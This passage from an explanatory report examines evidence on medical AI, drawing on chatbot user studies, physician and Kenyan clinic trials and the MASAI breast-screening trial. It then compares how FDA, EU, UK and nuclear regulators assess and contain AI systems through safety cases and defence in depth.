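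Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants often left out details the models needed. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 percent of its conversations, well below the models' rate when given the full scenario. Only about a third of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so people also failed to use many of the correct suggestions. The models often mixed good and bad advice, and Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) report in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that users struggled to tell the two apart.

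Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Science News describes two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

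Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, which were language models instructed to play the patient. These named a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. The likely reason is that a simulated user shares many of the chatbot's strengths. It writes clearly, repeats the important details of the scenario, reads the whole reply and recognises the best suggestion in it. *VeriSim* (2026) similarly criticises simulated patients in general as idealised and free of the communication barriers that real patients face.

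The participants were not ill, and someone with a severe headache might try harder or think less clearly than they did. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But the models could already identify the right condition in 95 percent of cases, so more medical knowledge alone could not have closed most of the gap.

### Doctors with a language model

Even doctors, who know which details matter, may not get the full benefit of a model's ability. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

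A second trial gave a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, for example whether to order another test. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The gap therefore depends on the task as well as the user. Both trials used written cases, which supply the relevant facts in advance.

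A chatbot can reduce the burden on users by leading the conversation, as AMIE does. In a randomised trial in China, Tao, Zhou and Ding tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Patients who used it rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 on average, compared with 3.44 for those who did not. Patients who used it alone did as well as those who had help from staff. These results are encouraging, but communication ratings don't measure whether patients were diagnosed correctly or became healthier.

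### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is the best example of laboratory results carrying over to patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

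Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported how many cancers the screening found, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
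| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Interval cancers are more informative, since they include tumours that screening missed. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. The trial has not shown whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

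In 2019, Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an earlier version of the software with 101 radiologists on stored mammograms. The software had an AUC of 0.84, compared with an average of 0.81 for the radiologists. This result suggested that the software could safely help decide which images needed a second reader, but no one could predict from it how many more cancers radiologists would find with the software's help.

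### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. AI Consult, a language-model tool, checks their notes as they write. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinical officer decides whether to change anything.

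Penda and OpenAI ran the first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, Muriuki reports in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (2025). But doctors judged the errors from visit records, so a clinician could appear to make fewer errors by writing better notes.

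Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients did better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with a version of the tool based on GPT-4o. They randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because a clinician who learned something from the tool with one patient would remember it with the next.

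Patients who see the same clinician tend to have more similar results, so randomising clinicians makes each patient less informative. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, the sample must be larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5. On that assumption, the 9,347 patients they analysed provided about as much information as 6,200 patients randomised individually.

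The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

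The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

Other results were better. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as good when the clinician had access to AI. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the language model, although the rate of correct antibiotic use did not change detectably.

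The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them as safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3 percent and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their choice justified in just 28.4 percent. The model's advice was usually good, but much of its value was lost because clinicians often did not fully follow it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study in African primary care, reports a similar pattern. In only 8 percent of visits, clinicians fully removed a risk from their first notes after AI feedback.

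Individual patients can still benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate, and the clinical officer then listened to his heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. A single case doesn't show how often the tool helps.

*评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院* (林, 2026) quotes a Beijing surgeon on a recent *Nature Medicine* study in Uganda in which a fully automatic system failed to improve patients' outcomes. This is probably a reference to the Kenyan trial, which appeared in the same journal in 2026 and also found no improvement, although clinicians in that trial kept control of every decision.

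Assessors who see only the notes can't easily tell better decisions from better notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan and then revise it after AI feedback if they wished. Doctors at the clinic examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check that did not depend on anyone's writing.

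### From a correct answer to a better outcome

The Kenyan results make sense if a model's benefit depends on a chain of events. Ignoring any new errors the model causes, the share of patients it saves from a bad outcome is roughly

clinician's error rate × share of errors the model catches × share of those the clinician corrects × chance that an error causes harm.

Suppose clinicians make an error with 20 percent of patients, the model catches 80 percent of the errors, clinicians correct 30 percent of those, and one uncorrected error in ten leads to treatment failure. The model then prevents 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0048 failures per patient, or about five per 1,000. These rates are invented, but the result is close to the trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000. A model that caught every error would prevent only six. If clinicians corrected 60 percent of the caught errors, the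 original model would prevent nearly ten.

A benchmark measures only the second factor, and only if its cases resemble those in which clinicians go wrong. In MASAI, the other factors were strong because the software received the same kind of image as in earlier tests and its score automatically determined how many radiologists would read each image. In the Oxford study, users had to supply the information and then pick out the right advice, and they could fail at either step. In Kenya, clinicians supplied adequate information in most cases but often did not act on the answer.

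### Objections to trials

Trials cost much more than benchmarks. Running AI Consult cost a few cents per patient, but measuring its effect required phone calls to patients 3 and 14 days after each visit and a panel of six doctors to judge the outcomes. *AI as an intervention* therefore recommends making good use of stored data and silent trials first. A cheaper intermediate step is to have clinicians review a model's suggestions for past patients. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each received $1,000 to review 80 cases without knowing whether the suggestions came from a model or from the original clinician. Such a review can reveal bad advice, but it doesn't affect any patient's treatment.

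Waiting for trial results can also harm patients. In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, and women elsewhere may have missed that benefit while the trial ran. But nobody knew beforehand that screening with AI would find more cancers without also missing more. Rolling out a worse system early could have harmed many more women than took part in the trial.

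Language models also change faster than researchers can publish. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025, and a journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, OpenAI had released several models stronger than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. The findings about how people behave may hold for longer, because a better model will help little if clinicians still ignore good advice. But a newer model might explain its warnings more clearly, so a hospital cannot assume that staff will respond to it the same way.

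Most trials are too small to detect modest benefits. For individually randomised patients, the number needed in each group to detect a change in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 percent. With the design effect of 1.5, this takes about 6,900 patients in total, and the team aimed for 9,000 to allow for losses and other uncertainties. Halving treatment failures was an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.6 percent would take about 52,000 patients.

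Rare harms are even harder to detect. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events in the Kenyan trial to AI. Even if they were right every time, finding no AI-caused events among 4,693 patients would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,600, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a tool used in a million visits could seriously harm around 600 people. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, so monitoring after approval may be the only way to detect the rarest harms.

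## What health and nuclear regulators require before use

Few laws require a trial like the one in Kenya before a hospital can use a model. Regulators bind manufacturers and plant operators through legislation and publish guidance on the evidence they would like to see. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company that departs from guidance has to persuade reviewers that its own method is good enough. Most demands for external validation and subgroup testing appear in guidance.

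### The FDA's three routes

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually doesn't require a clinical trial, and a test on stored images is often enough. A new type of device with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route, and manufacturers of later products can use that device as their point of comparison. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies.

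Standards can slip when reviewers compare each new device with an earlier one. If they accept five detectors in a row that are each one percentage point less sensitive than the last, the newest will be five points less sensitive than the original. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced such chains of comparisons for AI devices and found that more than a third began with a device that had no AI.

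The FDA can also set binding conditions, called special controls, for a type of device. One set covers software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The manufacturer must test the software on enough cases from important patient groups and types of imaging equipment to estimate its performance in each. Subgroup testing is legally required for this software but may only be recommended for other products. FDA staff review the manufacturer's test report and normally do not run the model themselves, so the process lacks the protection of a blind test set.

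In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It advises manufacturers to keep test data independent of training data, report results for relevant subgroups and plan how they will monitor performance after release. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An earlier FDA list had made it a second-tier priority.

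### Updates approved in advance

Retraining can change a model's behaviour even when its held-out score stays the same, but requiring a full application for every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing faults. Since 2022, US law has allowed a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

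The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The manufacturer tests each update itself under a plan that the FDA has checked.

A plan that permits an update whenever the retrained model passes a set test can let a worse model through if the company can retry the test. Suppose a company retrains its model 20 times, and every new version is slightly worse than the old one but has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for the version the company wants to release.

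### Performance after release

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. The agency can require studies after approval in some cases, but no general US rule makes manufacturers measure an AI device's accuracy at the hospitals that use it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure real-world performance, detect a decline and respond to it.

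The agency has also started a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data on digital health devices without first obtaining marketing authorisation. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The pilot could produce evidence that stored data cannot, but patients use the product before the FDA has completed its usual review.

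### The evidence behind cleared devices

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the manufacturer reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the test. Manufacturers reported testing at more than one site for just 37 of the 130 devices, and an analysis of demographic subgroups for 17.

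Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a later survey of 903 devices. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and said they had done none for 218. Only 41 of the studies were prospective and only 12 were randomised. Results by sex were available for 145 devices and by age for 117.

The counts depend on definitions. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) classed 148 of 521 devices, or 28 percent, as prospectively validated, far above the share in the other two surveys. They found no published clinical validation for 226 devices. All three surveys relied on public information, and a manufacturer may have given the FDA test results that its public summary omits. A hospital choosing a product usually sees only the public summary.

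Small test sets make the missing subgroup results harder to estimate. The median test in the 2021 survey had about 300 cases. If 30 of them came from a minority group and half of those patients were ill, the test would contain 15 ill patients from that group. A model that detected 14 of the 15 would have an estimated sensitivity of 93 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 68 to almost 100 percent.

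Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) examined recall records for 950 AI devices. Sixty had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls, about 43 percent of them within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls, but the companies and types of device also differed, so this does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

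### Proposals for generative AI

The FDA's usual tests suit a model with one task and a fixed set of answers, but a language model can answer almost any question and may phrase its reply differently each time. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to these devices.

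Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that the FDA suggests judging risk by the clinical significance of a device's output and the device's autonomy. Before release, the manufacturer would put the device through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, first testing it on benchmarks and then confirming its performance in a clinical setting. The clinical step is essential because models that excel on exam questions have done much worse with real users.

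Many products will run on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model. If that company changes the model, a medical product can behave differently even though its manufacturer changed nothing. Katten therefore lists monitoring of the underlying model among the issues the FDA raises. A foundation model's developer might also file technical information with the agency for device manufacturers to use. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device manufacturer would still have to show safety and effectiveness.

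None of this is binding. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is not even draft guidance and consists largely of background to 26 questions. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the two axes but warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The AMA, which represents physicians, also wants oversight to depend on risk.

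### Advice tools outside the device rules

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device in the United States. Under a 2016 law, the exemption covers software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, not patients, in making decisions.
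- It lets them review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads X-rays is regulated as a medical device, but one that compares a prescription with published guidelines may be exempt. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption, including for some software that offers a single recommendation. No federal reviewer checks the accuracy of exempt tools before use, and the hospital has to decide which tests to run.

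The last condition assumes that a professional who can see the reasons will notice bad advice. That is plausible when the advice comes from a rule taken from a guideline, but less so when it comes from a language model, whose explanations can be convincing but wrong. Doctors with little time may also accept or ignore advice without reading the reasons.

Software for general wellness can also fall outside FDA review. MedTech Dive describes a generative AI feature that Dexcom added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no submission. A general chatbot may also fall outside the rules if its developer does not market it for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people use it for both.

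RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. A centre can test a model on its own patients, which removes much of the data shift between hospitals, but it may lack the staff to test it well.

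### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a class that requires review by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government to check manufacturers' evidence. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and monitor the device after sale. For most software, the evaluation can use published studies or stored data instead of a new clinical trial. EU guidance advises manufacturers to show that the software's output relates to the patient's condition, is calculated correctly and helps in practice.

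The share of AI radiology products on the European market with peer-reviewed evidence has grown. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found such evidence for only 36 of 100 products, and a later survey by the same group found it for about two thirds of 173. Much of that evidence concerned technical performance or diagnostic accuracy rather than the effect on patients.

The EU's AI Act would add duties for medical AI that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers would have to use representative data, set measures and thresholds before testing, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. Setting thresholds beforehand would have much the same advantage as the robustness specifications researchers have proposed. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. In December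 2025, it also proposed removing medical devices from the part of the Act that applies these duties directly.

Great Britain kept an older version of the EU rules, which places much diagnostic software in the lowest-risk class, so manufacturers can certify that software without an outside check. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed moving more of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, it has also required manufacturers to monitor devices more actively after sale.

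The MHRA runs a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies on products that don't fit well under current rules. It began with a small pilot in 2024 and took seven products into a second phase. They examine problems such as invented statements in a language model's output and ways to monitor a model after release. Participation is voluntary and does not replace certification. In October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

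### The nuclear safety case

A nuclear operator in Britain must justify its plant with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. The operator must show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess the argument. The law sets this goal but leaves the method to the operator, so no regulation requires a particular benchmark or number of test cases for an AI model.

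ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) divides such a case for an AI system into three claims:

- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will continue to meet them.

A held-out or external test supports only the second claim. The operator needs other evidence that the requirements cover every situation that matters, and a plan for detecting changes in sensors, materials or working methods.

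The safety case also depends on defence in depth, the use of several independent safety layers. If nobody can establish how often an AI component fails, the operator can assume that it always gives the worst possible output and show that the other layers, which must work without the model, still prevent an accident. The operator then doesn't have to predict the model's accuracy.

US nuclear rules prescribe more of the engineering. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations require quality controls, and safety systems must meet standards on matters such as independence. The NRC's regulatory guides describe methods its staff accept, but operators may propose others. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* finds that plants are focusing on AI uses unrelated to safety, and that regulators are considering filling gaps with guidance instead of new rules.

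### Principles from three regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the shared view of the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The regulators sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is, as the FDA did two years later.

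When a failure would be serious but people can check the AI's output before acting on it, as with a tool that helps to design a safety system, the regulators call for a robust checking process. When a serious failure could happen too fast for anyone to check, as with AI that controls or protects a reactor, either the AI must work properly or a more reliable system must limit the damage. The regulators accept that for some uses no conventional system may be able to limit the damage, which would make the AI very hard for the operator to justify.

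A use of AI that seems harmless can still affect safety. In the regulators' example, a plant uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance to skip. Poorer maintenance causes more unplanned turbine trips, and each trip may shut down the reactor and place a demand on its protection system. Suppose that system fails on one demand in 10,000. If shutdowns rise from one a year to three, the expected rate of failed shutdowns rises from one to three every 10,000 years, even though the AI does not act on the protection system directly.

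The regulators conclude that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. The first conclusion is too broad, because failure-free tests can put an upper bound on the probability of failure on demand for a network with fixed weights and a well-known operational profile. But few AI applications have such a profile, and the regulators' caution is justified for those that don't.

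A conventional system can contain a failure by restricting the AI's outputs to a safe range, as the weak auxiliary rod did in the experiment at PUR-1. Engineers can also split a large system into modules so that a fault is easier to trace. A human supervisor provides less protection than it might seem, because people may stop checking a system that nearly always works.

The regulators also warn against moving a model to a new setting without testing it there. A camera system trained to spot fire in an auxiliary building may work differently in a room full of safety equipment. Using one hospital's X-ray model at another hospital raises the same problem.

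### Seventy-one guides with possible gaps

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to find out whether its rules could accommodate AI. The institute examined more than 500 regulatory guides and found possible gaps in 71. The NRC concludes that its framework is generally sufficient but needs clarification in places. The NRC says some of its pages now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.

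Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories of gap. Many guides assume that people will carry out tasks, such as periodic inspections, that an AI system might do instead. Others cover computations but give too little guidance on judging those made by a learned model. For emergency core cooling, the regulations require physics-based models with particular properties, so a developer could not simply substitute a neural network with a lower average error.

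Guides on preoperational testing list the systems a plant should test before startup, but they may omit AI. The institute expects plants to fully test any AI in a safety system, including how it behaves when the software malfunctions and whether it fails safely. It also recommends that they test every AI system for cybersecurity, even those with no safety role. These are recommendations for future guidance, not current AI-specific requirements.

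The institute wants guidance on what developers should do beyond the usual held-out test. It also recommends systems that recognise inputs very different from the training data and stop abnormal outputs from spreading.

In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) lists the institute's proposals for guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design and prediction testing. An NRC working group considered nine ways to proceed and recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring. The options it favoured less included writing new regulations, revising the guides one at a time, relying on general AI standards and changing nothing. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

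At a symposium in March 2026, NRC staff and two national laboratories presented a draft report on the agency's tabletop evaluation (a trial review on paper) of AI that monitors the condition of equipment, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

### Welds and waste in a British sandbox

ONR and other regulators spent seven months up to March 2026 discussing specific AI proposals with nuclear companies. They wrote mock assurance cases and looked for weaknesses. The table shows three of the proposals.

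| Task | Performance | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in X-rays of welds | Target: 90% detection of serious defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews flagged films and samples the rest |
| Judge how runny waste sludge is from video | Target: right on at least two drops in every three | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the container |
| Pick out specific items of waste | Current detection: about 80% | A gamma detector checks the items picked out |

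The weld target is the current industry standard. By the formula for failure-free tests, the model would meet it by finding all of 29 randomly chosen serious defects. If it missed one, it would need to find 45 of 46. Good welds rarely have defects, so developers may need to use artificial examples or data from other work. Results on those might not hold for real welds.

The training and test sets for the weld model also contained no normal images, so the test can measure how well the model finds or classifies defects, but not how often it raises false alarms on sound welds. Most real welds are sound. The radiographer's sampling adds only limited protection against misses. If the model missed 10 percent of serious defects and the radiographer checked one in 20 of the films it cleared, about 9.5 percent of serious defects would still go undetected.

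Judging three drops of sludge together helps if the errors are independent, because a model that is right on 80 percent of single drops would be right on at least two of three about 90 percent of the time. However, drops of the same sludge under the same lighting may well produce the same error. In the sorting task, the gamma detector can correct the AI's wrong choices, but it does not check items that the AI overlooked. The current manual process sends no waste to the wrong category, so the new one has a high standard to match.

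The weld system could save about £20 million on a typical new plant, and automatic sorting could save more than £400 million across Britain's nuclear clean-up sites. Automatic sorting would also keep workers away from radiation. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with existing rules. This finding is not a formal regulatory position, and whether each system is safe enough still depends on its detailed design.

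ONR also summarises its separate April 2026 research report, which found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. The report concluded, however, that operators could use AI successfully in many applications if they combined it with other technology.

### RegLab and the limits of explanation

The International RegLab Project, run by the OECD NEA, used a similar method across several countries. Its first cycle concerned AI that monitors live data from a nuclear plant and flags anomalies. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how participants developed a hypothetical use, wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and the environment, and examined both in two workshops. Regulators or technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States supported the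 project.

OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says that participants expected an AI system to detect problems earlier and possibly reduce costs. They wanted it to justify its output in a form that auditors could check and measure. However, they concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety implications are high, and defence in depth remains the foundation.

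If an AI system flags a pump and shows that its decision rests on rising vibration, an engineer can check the reading and judge whether the warning makes sense. But if the system misses a failing pump, it gives no warning and no explanation to check. Even a clear explanation of one decision does not show how often the system will be wrong. Dennis told Nextgov (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025) that existing regulations are fairly flexible, but that checking explainability against them is harder.

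RegLab's participants also asked for representative, well-managed data, and recommended that working groups develop standards for verification and validation. Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The project did not test any models, so its findings are the considered judgement of regulators and industry.

### Measured errors or limited consequences

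Health regulators tend to accept a model whose error rate is known and tolerable, then rely on monitoring to catch problems. Nuclear regulators tend to limit what an unproven component can affect. A practical reason for the difference is that a reactor protection system can usually shut the reactor down safely when in doubt. A diagnostic model often has no safe option, because a false alarm can lead to needless surgery and a missed disease can kill.

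The case for the health approach is that current care also contains errors. If doctors miss 8 percent of cases of a disease and a model misses 5 percent, using the model would prevent 300 missed diagnoses among 10,000 ill patients. Rejecting the model because it falls short of near-perfect reliability would leave those patients worse off. Errors in medicine are also common enough to count, so a hospital can find out within months whether a model is as accurate as claimed.

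The calculation fails if the 5 percent miss rate does not hold in the hospital. At a 10 percent miss rate, the model would add 200 missed diagnoses instead. The public record contains few prospective or subgroup tests that would reveal this in advance, and monitoring often depends on someone noticing and reporting a mistake. Missed diagnoses can go unnoticed for years while they harm patients.

The nuclear approach is better suited to situations that engineers did not foresee. A safe limit on an AI controller's output works for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, provided the engineers chose the limit correctly and the system that enforces it does not fail. This makes the approach suitable for accidents that happen too rarely for engineers to estimate their frequency from records, and that are too serious to learn about by letting them happen.

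Under this approach, operators may forgo useful AI where no conventional backup exists, and workers may continue to do dangerous jobs by hand. Keeping AI out of safety functions also means that little evidence accumulates about how it performs in them. To ease this problem, ONR suggests that an operator could begin with strict controls on a system that fails safely, measure its errors during early operation, and then relax any control that the evidence shows is unnecessary.

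Healthcare and the nuclear industry can each adopt methods from the other. A hospital could let a model suggest insulin doses while a simple program blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Health authorities in England already require suppliers of many clinical IT systems to write a safety case, and hospitals that install those systems to write their own. Nuclear regulators can accept a measured detection rate for weld inspection, because developers can collect or make enough defective welds to estimate it.
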